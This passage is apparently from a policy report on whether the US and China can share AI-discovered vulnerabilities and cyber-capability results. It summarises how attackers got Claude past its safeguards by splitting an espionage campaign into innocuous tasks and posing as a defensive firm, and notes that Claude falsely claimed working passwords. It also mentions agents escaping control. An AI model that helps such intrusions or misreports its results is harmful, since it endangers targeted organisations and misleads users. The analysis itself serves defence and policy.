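Anthropic does not offer its services in China. In September 2025, seven months before it announced Mythos Preview, the company extended this restriction to companies with majority owners in China or other unsupported regions, wherever those companies operate, according to Mosk. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group therefore cannot use Anthropic's models either. The restriction limits who can search for flaws with these models, but it does not stop Anthropic from reporting a flaw to a Chinese maker.

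Microsoft restricts the flaw details themselves. Since 2008, its Active Protections Program has given selected security companies advance notice of flaws so that they can detect attacks as soon as a patch comes out. In July 2025, attackers used flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, to break into hundreds of organisations. Microsoft linked the attacks to three groups based in China.

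That August, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had looked into a possible leak from the programme and limited what some members receive. Companies in countries that require them to report flaws to the government no longer get code that demonstrates a flaw. They get a more general description, and only when the patch comes out.

The two-day duty in the 2021 rules does not clearly apply to a security company that does not make SharePoint, just as it does not clearly apply to 360 for flaws in Office. Any commitment the company has made to supply flaws to the CNNVD is therefore a stronger reason for this limit than the 2021 rules.

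#### Suspicion and proof

Microsoft has publicly identified at least one leak from the programme. In 2012 it expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, for breaching its nondisclosure agreement, after code demonstrating a Windows flaw appeared online. The breach did not show that the Chinese state had received the code.

The evidence about SharePoint is mostly timing. According to Trend Micro, a security company in the programme, Microsoft notified members on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, and the first known attempts to exploit the flaws also came on 7 July, a day before the patch. Someone may have leaked the details. Others may also have found the flaw themselves, since they knew a serious one existed after a researcher demonstrated an attack on SharePoint at a hacking contest in Berlin that May. Microsoft has not published evidence that a member was responsible.

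Chinese hacking contests are another suspected source of flaws for the state. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that in chat records leaked from the contractor i-SOON, employees mentioned a request to the Ministry of Public Security for zero-days found at the Tianfu Cup. Winnona DeSombre Bernsen, an Atlantic Council fellow who studied the records, called the contest a "likely vulnerability feeder system" for the ministry. The request suggests that i-SOON believed the ministry had the flaws, but does not show that it received any. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson told Insurance Journal that the reporting rules aim to prevent leaks.

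Scott and colleagues cite a stronger case. MIT Technology Review reported in 2021 that hackers had used a prize-winning iPhone exploit from the first Tianfu Cup to spy on Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China, before Apple fixed the flaws. This links a particular finding to a particular attack, which none of the evidence about the MIIT's platform does. But the attack took place in 2018, before the 2021 rules existed.

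### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The American government also restricted access to a model that can find flaws. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Both are versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was available to the public with safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a limited group.

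The order restricted access only for foreigners, but it covered them anywhere, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not separate users by nationality at short notice, so it cut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it believed officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, which essentially meant asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. Anthropic had seen the method used to find a few minor, known flaws, and said other public models could find them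 too. Outsiders can't judge whether officials had stronger evidence.

#### The legal authority

The letter relied on two legal provisions. The first, a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, a Commerce regulation, lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an export will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Neither provision is the cybersecurity rule that contains ACE.

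National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Mondaq's article raises several doubts about it. Commerce had previously tried to control a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, but not the model itself. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had advised that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. A bill in Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have that power. And a rule about military intelligence in certain countries is an unusual basis for restricting every foreigner.

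An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority. On 26 June, Lutnick let certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, reported on 1 July that Commerce had lifted the controls without ever explaining them. Their withdrawal left unresolved whether the government had the authority to impose them.

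The order made little difference to Chinese companies, because Anthropic's own terms already barred them. It mattered more to defenders in allied countries and to foreign engineers at American companies. The order applied to use of the model, so it did not stop Anthropic from reporting flaws the model had already found.

### Delay or prevention

The restrictions on flaw details mostly end when someone publishes the flaw. BIS does not control published information, China's clause covers only unpublished flaws, and Microsoft still sends its Chinese partners a description with the patch. These barriers therefore arguably delay defence more than they prevent it.

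This is largely right for a product such as Windows. A Chinese hospital can install Microsoft's patch on the same day as an American one. But it loses preparation time, because its security company can't start writing detection rules until the patch comes out, when attackers can study it too. This can matter a great deal when attackers move quickly, as they did with the PHP flaws.

Delay does more harm when attackers are already using a flaw. Mosk cites research that found such flaws stay unpatched for a median of 9 days and an average of 34 after someone detects the attack. A private warning could help defenders during that time, but China's clause would stop a Chinese finder from sending one to an American hospital.

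The argument also assumes that a fix arrives, but for open-source projects it often doesn't. If Anthropic publishes an unpatched flaw after 90 days, users everywhere learn that they are exposed, but attackers also learn about the flaw.

Publication does even less to offset Anthropic's ownership restriction, because a flaw has to be found before anyone can publish it. Chinese companies benefit when Anthropic searches open-source code that they also use. But private code is harder for outsiders to search, and a Chinese company can't use Mythos to search its own. It can use Chinese models instead, but any flaw that only Mythos would have found may stay in the product for years.

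Some delay may also be worth accepting, because every additional recipient might leak. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten partners in an advance-notice programme each had a 1% chance of leaking in a given month. The chance of at least one leak would be about 10% that month and about 70% over a year. That risk is a reason Microsoft might cut off a whole group of partners without proof against any of them. A leak before the patch would expose every SharePoint user, including those in China, whereas the new limit delays protection only for customers of the partners that lost access.

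## What each country reveals about AI hacking capability

The laws and company rules that restrict disclosure of unpublished flaws mostly don't apply to test scores. A score doesn't reveal any particular flaw, but the records behind it can show how a state's tools work and which defences they beat. Governments therefore have reasons to keep some results secret even when those results reveal no flaws.

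### What a cyber evaluation contains

On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, about a test of three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network (known as a cyber range). AISI once relied on public hacking puzzles, which *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes as too simple and unrealistic for advanced models. AISI later built ranges with a planted route to the goal. Zero Energy has no planted route, so the models had to find their own.

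The range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate systems for office work, administration and research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models started on a computer connected to the network, without any login details. AISI told them only their goal, which was to recover the stored form of the research administrator's password. An attacker can often use this stored form to log in.

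Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

An evaluation like this has several parts, and some are much safer to publish than others:

| Part | What a rival could learn from it | Safe to publish? |
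|---|---|---|
| Headline score | Roughly how capable the model is | Usually |
| Test conditions | How far to trust the score | Usually |
| Task list | What the testers worry about, and what to train a model on | Samples only |
| Transcripts | Each step of the attack, including any new method | Only after a check for usable methods and unfixed flaws |
| Scaffolding | How to get better results from its own models | Simple versions only |
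| Record of what the defences detected | Which attacks go unnoticed | Rarely, for real networks |

A task list can reveal targets. If an American agency tested its models on a particular Chinese firewall, the list would suggest that the agency wanted to get through it. Developers could also train a model on published tasks, which would make its later scores meaningless. AISI publishes part of its material for some tests, and in its Frontier AI Trends Report it describes the tasks it shows as "representative subsets" of a larger collection.

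Transcripts are the riskiest part of a finding to share when a model does something new. On Zero Energy, the two Astra models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. A full transcript of that work could serve as instructions for attacking real Windows networks with the same protections. The finding would then contain a security flaw, or something close to one, and the usual arguments about disclosure would apply.

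Scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it run commands, use hacking tools and keep track of a long task. Better scaffolding can raise the same model's score, as AISI acknowledges about its own results. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that the whole system, including the tools and the degree of autonomy, creates the risk, and that tests of models alone understate it. Booz Allen sells cyber services to the American government and benefits if the threat appears large, but AISI's evidence supports it on this point. If a state published its best scaffolding, its rivals could use it to improve their own models' performance.

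### The classified American benchmark

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order behind Gold Eagle, calls for a "classified benchmarking process" to measure AI models' hacking abilities. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had to build it by 1 August, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

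The NSA's director applies the threshold after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The order, as published by the White House, lets the agencies share assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". It gives neither group a right to see them, and it doesn't mention foreign governments or the public.

On 3 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House had also finished the order's voluntary framework for early access to models by the deadline, but would not disclose its contents, who had read it or when companies would start using it. Two days later, Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the White House had no plan to publish the framework.

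The White House told developers that the testing programme would exclude open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and modify, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). In late August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to all AI models, but did not name the participating companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had submitted its Astra model and had found the review "productive". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* notes that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say who took part.

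So the public knows who sets the threshold and who applies it, but not what the threshold is. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. It seems not to prevent this in every case, since AISI, a British agency, tested two of OpenAI's strongest models with their safeguards switched off. But Britain is a close ally, so its access is weak evidence of what Washington would allow for China.

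#### Arguments about the secrecy

The main reason to classify the benchmark is that a rival who saw the tests could work out which attacks the American government can detect. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts this but objects that the secrecy also keeps the results from many of the security staff who protect American infrastructure. A hospital, for example, would want to know if an unreleased model can beat a common defence that it relies on.

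Outsiders also can't catch the government's mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and applies it, with no outside check. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which already hold security clearances, assess the models as a third party. Rosen and O'Brien, in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, quote a colleague who thinks government testers alone may be too slow to keep up with new models.

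Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a general measure of computing power or capability, so that developers know whether a review applies to them. This seems a good compromise. A sentence such as "the model can take over a well-defended company network without human help" would give China very little information that AISI has not already published, and nobody could reconstruct the tests from it.

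The NSA has a further conflict of interest, because it measures how dangerous the models are and also has reasons to use them. In May, Representative Jim Himes said it would be "insane" not to give the agency the most capable hacking tools (Defense One (2026)). The NSA could therefore use a high score on the benchmark both to warn defenders and to choose tools for its own hackers, and a foreign government would assume that it does both.

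Critics disagree about how voluntary the arrangement is. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told his followers that a company can decline to hand over its model but cannot contest the NSA's label. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* goes further. Its main example is GPT-5.6. OpenAI first released that model to a small group in June, at the government's request, two weeks after Commerce had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. The order says that it authorises no licensing. But a company that has watched a competitor lose its product may not feel free to refuse, and rivals can infer from a delayed release that officials found something that worried them.

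### What other testers publish

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has been the more open American tester. In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it test their models before release, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. CAISI's ExploitBench scores let outsiders compare American and Chinese models on the same scale.

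That openness may be ending. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office, written soon after the June order, cites reports that CAISI was directed to stop publishing its findings. The letter doesn't confirm the reports, and it is unclear whether such a direction is in force. If it is, the public would depend mainly on companies and a British agency to learn what American models can do.

Some of the most informative results of late 2026 come from AISI and two private testers, Irregular and Vals:

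| Tester and test | Result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12, GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11, GPT-5.6 Sol none | Simulated network, no internet, no human defenders, safeguards off |
| Irregular, FrontierCyber, "Hard" level | GPT-6 Astra 39%, GPT-5.6 Sol 17% | Search for new flaws in real software and hardware |
| Irregular, CyScenarioBench | GPT-6 Astra 59%, GPT-5.6 Sol 27% | Complete attacks with several stages |
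| Vals, two company networks | OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol Daybreak about 81% of objectives, DeepSeek 73% | Simulated networks; the OpenAI model is open only to approved users |

The FrontierCyber results in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* are closest to real vulnerability hunting, so they also need the most care before publication. GPT-6 Astra solved 30% of the "Medium" challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 15%. Both models did better on "Hard" challenges, but neither solved any at the highest level, "Elite". They may have done better on "Hard" than on "Medium" because the labels reflect what human experts find difficult, or there may be too few challenges at each level for the differences to mean much.

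#### How to read the Zero Energy result

AISI calls its result "a floor, not a ceiling" (The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026)). This is reasonable as a measure of what the models can do, because a larger budget, better scaffolding or help from a skilled human could have improved their performance.

The result may overstate how often the models would break into real companies. Automated protection was running, but nobody was watching for an attack or responding to one. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because it did not work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router also let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking in from outside. Peter Haigh, a deputy technology chief at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre,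 cautioned that the test did not prove that AI could reliably defeat any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

A headline could easily leave out these details, but they greatly affect what another government should conclude. A Chinese official who saw only "12 of 12" might think that American models could already hack into any ministry in Beijing. The conditions show that AISI tested something narrower, and publishing them does little to help an attacker.

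AI models' hacking capability has improved quickly. Before April 2026, no publicly released model had completed The Last Ones, AISI's earlier 32-step cyber range. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that GPT-6 Astra, released about five months later, solved the much harder Zero Energy. AISI had spent five months building that range, and two OpenAI models solved it the first time it was used. The NSA's benchmark will presumably go out of date just as quickly, so a score that a government shares late may no longer reflect what current models can do.

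### What China publishes

China's government-backed AI safety organisations seem to publish much less about hacking. The China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of Chinese institutions formed in 2025, represents the country in discussions with bodies like AISI but does not appear to have published comparable cyber results. The most detailed official or semi-official tests came from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed institute. In July 2025, its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* assessed Chinese and foreign models for seven kinds of risk and concluded that none had reached even its early-warning line for cyber attacks. The models it tested are now several generations old.

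Company reports often don't measure hacking capability. In its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, for example, DeepSeek compared the safety of R1's answers with that of other models' answers. Such a comparison can show whether a model refuses a request for malicious code, but not how far it would get inside a company's network if it complied.

China publishes fewer test results than the United States, but Chinese companies reveal a great deal by releasing the weights of many of the country's best-known models. The NSA, AISI or a private tester can download a DeepSeek model and measure its hacking capability without asking anyone in China. The June order's benchmarking clause covers "AI models" in general, so American officials could be doing this even though their voluntary programme excludes open-weight models. Chinese testers do not have access to the weights of Mythos Preview or GPT-6 Astra.

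#### The 20–30% gap

In June 2026, 360's founder, Zhou Hongyi, said the best Chinese models were 20% to 30% behind the most capable Western ones. The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos* reports that 360 tries to close the gap by combining models with security expertise and automated tools.

Zhou did not say what he was measuring, and the size of the gap depends heavily on the test:

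| Test | American score | Chinese score | Chinese score lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, against Mythos Preview | 57.2 | 21.4 (GLM-5.2) | 63% |
| ExploitBench, against GPT-5.5 | 40.7 | 21.4 (GLM-5.2) | 47% |
| Vals, both networks | 81% | 73% (DeepSeek) | 10% |
| Vals, harder network only | 27 of 31 | 21 of 31 (DeepSeek) | 22% |

Only the last comparison falls within Zhou's range, and Vals ran its test months after he spoke, on newer models. The ExploitBench scores come from Mosk, and the Vals results come from Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. The score gaps also don't reflect price. An attempt with DeepSeek cost $2 to $3, against $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model, so an attacker could make at least five attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with the OpenAI model.

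AISI measures the gap in time, which is easier to interpret. It found that open models lagged by four to seven months, down from six to ten months in its 2025 tests, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were among the open models that had caught up with older closed systems. However, AISI warns that this does not predict how soon open models will repeat the larger jump that came with Mythos Preview. Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.2, expected a Chinese model of that class before the first quarter of 2027. He has a product to promote, but outsiders can soon check his forecast, unlike Zhou's percentage.

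### What neither government shows

Model scores are a poor guide to what a state's hackers can do, because hackers can use models built in other countries. In April, a general at Cyber Command said the command was building systems that could switch between models from any supplier, in case operators wanted "an open-source made-in-China model" (Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026)). Chinese hackers have used American models.

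The United States has not made public the threshold, the scores behind it or the NSA's own scaffolding. China has published no government threshold and no results from any tests by the Ministry of State Security or the military. It is also unclear whether Chinese companies have stronger models that they haven't released. For both countries, there is almost no public evidence of how well AI attacks work against alert human defenders, which would matter more to a ministry than most benchmark scores.

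### Conceal or reveal

Revealing a military capability may deter a rival, but the state loses the chance to use it by surprise and the rival can start working on a defence. Using Cold War cases, the political scientists Brendan Green and Austin Long argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020) that states are more willing to reveal a capability if they have other ways of doing the same job and if the rival would struggle to counter it.

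The choice can be written as a simple comparison. Let *p* be the chance that the rival believes the claim, *d* the gain if it then holds back, *c* the chance that the revelation lets it block the capability, and *v* what the state would lose if that happened. Revealing the capability pays if

*pd* > *cv*

Suppose *d* is 4 and *v* is 5. If the state reveals a working exploit, the rival will certainly believe it (*p* = 1) but will almost certainly patch the flaw (*c* = 0.9). The gain is 4 and the expected loss is 4.5, so the state should keep the exploit secret. If it publishes a credible test score instead, *p* might be 0.5 and *c* only 0.1, because no single patch protects against a model that can find new flaws. The gain is 2 and the expected loss is 0.5. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a state could sensibly publish scores while hiding exploits.

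The comparison leaves out two possibilities. A government might want to reveal a low score to reassure others that its models are no threat. This is harder to do convincingly, because testers can get a low score from a strong model by giving it poor scaffolding or too little time. A rival who believes a claim of high capability might also hurry to catch up, in which case *d* is negative.

#### 360's nuclear comparison

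Zhou called Mythos's ability to find flaws and build attacks the equivalent of "cyber-nuclear weapons of the AI era". He argued that nuclear powers had avoided war because they deterred each other, and that China needed an equivalent deterrent.

The speech was a weak attempt at deterrence. Zhou gave the number of flaws his tool had found but cited no independent tests, so *p* was low. He also said that Chinese models were behind, which a state trying to frighten its rival would be unlikely to publicize. The speech makes more sense as an appeal to Chinese officials and customers to pay for tools like 360's.

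The comparison with nuclear weapons also has problems. Nuclear weapons deter because both sides expect their use to be unmistakable and catastrophic. Intelligence services routinely break into each other's computers, usually hoping to go unnoticed, and better tools have not stopped them. Booz Allen mentions reports that suspected Chinese hackers used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country by mid-August 2026. Deterrence might still work against the most destructive attacks, such as one on a power grid, but Zhou was talking about finding flaws, which states do mostly for spying.

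#### OpenAI's Critical designation

OpenAI said on 1 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. Under the 2025 version of that framework, a model is Critical if it can either find and exploit zero-days of all severities in many hardened, important systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

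OpenAI is a company, and it designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical to decide what safeguards the model needed, not to deter China. But the announcement had some of the effects the theory predicts. It was more believable than Zhou's because it came with a published definition and AISI's later result supported it. It also gave a rival little to counter, because knowing that the model is Critical does not tell a Chinese defender which flaw to patch.

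It is doubtful that the announcement deterred or reassured anyone. OpenAI limited access to the model's full hacking abilities, which might reassure a Chinese bank worried about criminals. The limits would reassure the Chinese military less, because OpenAI had also submitted the model to the American government.

An earlier case suggests that such news can do more to encourage a rival than to restrain it. Zhou used Mythos as his main argument that China could not wait to build its own tools. He also cited the American restrictions on Claude Fable 5 and said that Washington wanted "an absolute monopoly" on the capability. This is weak evidence of how Beijing thinks, because it comes from one speech by a man with something to sell.

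### When a finding becomes an accusation

Some of the most useful information about AI hacking comes from real attacks, but publishing it usually means naming the attackers. In November 2025 Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that hackers had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had succeeded in a small number of cases.

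The attackers broke the work into small tasks that looked harmless and told Claude it was helping a legitimate security firm with defensive testing. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Anthropic also reported that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results.

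All of this is a capability finding, because it describes how much of an attack AI could handle in 2025, how the attackers got past the safeguards and where the method failed. It would be as useful to a Chinese bank as to an American one. The report named no unfixed flaw, and most of the hacking tools the attackers used were ordinary and could be downloaded by anyone.

Anthropic also stated with "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was behind the campaign, which made its warning about a technique an accusation against a government as well. The attribution was useful to the targets, who needed to know what sort of attacker they faced, especially since a state group is likely to come back. But the report did not include the technical traces, such as internet addresses or code samples, that outside researchers normally use to check an attribution. Publishing those traces could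 have shown the hackers how Anthropic had caught them. A state faces the same trade-off when it reveals a capability.

China's foreign ministry replied that it was not familiar with the report and that China opposes hacking and acts against it under the law. Beijing has given similar answers to many earlier accusations. The ministry did not address how the attackers had misled the model or how much of the work the model had done. It had little reason to, because by discussing those details it would have seemed to accept Anthropic's account of the campaign.

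Anthropic could have published the technique first and the attribution later. Chinese defenders might then have been able to discuss the method without taking a position on who had used it. The separation would not have lasted long, because journalists would have asked who the attackers were, and people would have started guessing if an American company that bars Chinese customers had stayed silent. Withholding the attribution would also have delayed a warning that the targets of Chinese spying had good reason to want.

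## What the two countries could exchange without giving up secrets

Since 2015 the United States and China have repeatedly promised to cooperate against cyber threats, and in September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for warnings about AI incidents. These promises show what the two governments have been willing to tell each other and how easily such arrangements break down. None of them requires either government to reveal a flaw it is keeping secret.

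### Promises made in 2015

In July 2015 a United Nations group of government experts, with American and Chinese members, agreed on norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. One norm asks states to encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities and to share information about available remedies. A notice that a fix is urgent would fit this norm well. But the norm is not binding, and a state can encourage its companies to report flaws while its spies keep secret the ones they find.

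In the agreement Presidents Obama and Xi reached that September, both countries "welcome" the experts' report, according to the text in Akin Gump's *China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain*. EastWest Institute's *What Do the Obama-Xi Agreements Mean for Cyber?* explains that diplomats consider "welcome" stronger than "note" but much weaker than "endorse".

The rest of the agreement mostly concerned crime and theft. The two governments promised to respond promptly to each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*. They also promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking. The wording published by the U.S. Department of Justice limits this ban to theft meant to give companies a competitive advantage. The ban did not cover spying on governments, so neither country had to give up the flaws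 its spies used.

The Council on Foreign Relations reported that the agreement also provided for a hotline and a regular dialogue on cybercrime. According to the official summary, *First U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2015), ministers met in Washington on 1 December 2015, partly to review how quickly and how well each side had answered the other's requests.

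Adam Schiff, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, told the Los Angeles Times (2015) that China had often "said the right things" and then done little. The Congressional Research Service notes that American accusations of Chinese hacking persisted. Those accusations are weak evidence that the agreement failed, because some concern spying on the government, which the agreement never banned.

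Several such channels have closed for political reasons. The EastWest Institute notes that China suspended a working group after the United States indicted five Chinese army officers for hacking, and that the 2015 dialogue replaced it. The two governments held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that it did not continue after the American administration changed.

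An American official who described an unfixed flaw at a meeting with Chinese officials could be telling China's intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security (MSS), directly. Akin Gump's text names the MSS among the Chinese bodies in the 2015 dialogue, and Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* lists the MIIT among the participants in the earlier AI talks.

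### The incident channel of September 2026

American and Chinese officials discussed AI again in September 2026. *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) called these the first official talks devoted only to AI since President Trump returned to office. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue. They held its first session before Trump and Xi met in Washington, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

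After the summit, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the two official texts, which are almost identical. The main difference is that the American text uses Trump's preferred term for the technology, "super intelligence".

Neither text defines an incident. Earlier talks concerned AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026). Bessent has said future talks could cover AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). In mid-November, public statements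 still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country might trigger an alert. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA he expects the two sides to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo also said each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, because it can only warn the other about incidents it knows of.

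The channel is meant for reporting incidents rather than flaws, but an alert could involve both. Suppose an American company's agent escapes from a test and enters a Chinese hospital's network through a zero-day. If the American government describes the zero-day, it gives Chinese intelligence services a way into other networks. If it doesn't, the hospital may not be able to keep other intruders out. It would probably be best to tell the Chinese government which machines the agent entered and when, and to tell only the product's maker about the flaw. The hospital could then disconnect those machines until a patch arrived. Chinese investigators could still examine the machines, though, and perhaps work out the flaw.

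#### What has happened since

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). Six days later the Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and China objected.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more communication to guard against AI safety risks (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). In its account of the meeting, China promised greater cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

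The next day Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Trump said that he and Xi would also set up "joint guardrails", but did not say what these would be or when officials would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). It is unclear whether the dialogue session due in November took place, or whether the incident channel is working yet. The presidents expected to meet again in Miami in December.

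### Four exchanges, from cheapest to most costly

| Finding | What the governments could exchange | What the sender risks |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent-fix notices | The flaw's CVE number, the fixed version and a warning that attackers are using it | Access through that flaw, and a hint about what the sender can see |
| Aggregate counts | Yearly totals of flaws reported and fixed | Clues to how well its searches work |
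| Capability results | Scores and test conditions, without transcripts or tools | Its lead or weakness, and some surprise |
| Details of unfixed flaws | At most, which flaws both already hold | The flaw itself, and proof that the sender holds it |

The order is approximate, because a notice about an N-day that the sender's own spies use every day could harm the sender more than a yearly total would.

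#### Urgent-fix notices

CISA already publishes a list of flaws that attackers are using, and the MIIT published a warning about the PHP flaws. A private notice would therefore add little unless it arrived earlier or went to someone who could act on it. The time difference could make an early notice useful. If criminals began attacking Chinese hospitals at 9 a.m. in Beijing in winter, it would be 8 p.m. the previous evening in Washington, and American hospitals would have the night to install the patch.

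The notice could leave out the victims, the attackers and how the sender learned of the attacks. It should direct the receiver to the maker's own patch, so that a hospital in one country would not have to trust software from the other country's government. The legal barriers to sharing mostly concern unpublished flaws, so they would not normally stop such a notice.

Governments could hide their sources better by sending notices only about attacks that private security companies had also seen. This would delay the notices, but the receiver could no longer assume the information came from spying.

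An American agency using the PHP flaws against China's many unpatched servers, for example, would have good reason to oppose a notice about those flaws. It could withhold the notice, but if it did this often, China might infer from missing notices which flaws American spies were using.

#### Aggregate counts

The American yearly count and the CNVD's weekly ones measure different things, so neither government can learn much by comparing them. An exchange would need common definitions. Each government could share, for example, how many flaws found by AI its agencies had reported to vendors and how many of those the vendors had fixed within 90 days.

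Such figures would not help a hospital under attack, but they could show both governments where repair is slowest. If both depended on an open-source project with a long backlog, each could pay engineers to work on it without telling the other about a particular flaw.

If the yearly American total rose from 39 to 400 soon after the NSA gained access to a new model, Chinese officials could infer that the model had helped the agency find many more vulnerabilities. Yearly totals given as broad ranges for all products combined would reveal less.

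The numbers would also be hard to check. A government could publish a hash of each report it sent to a maker, as Anthropic does, and reveal the report after the fix. That would prove the report existed, but not that the government had counted every flaw it found. Neither government is likely to give a true count of the flaws it keeps secret, and neither would have much reason to believe the other's count.

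#### Capability results

Bessent's proposal to exchange testing practices comes closest to an exchange of capability findings. The two governments could agree on a simulated network, each run its own country's models on it, and exchange the scores and test conditions. The shared test would be separate from the classified American benchmark, so the benchmark would stay secret.

China would give up little, and less than the United States, by sharing scores for models whose weights are already public. Washington would therefore probably want results for unreleased Chinese models in return, and Beijing might refuse to provide them.

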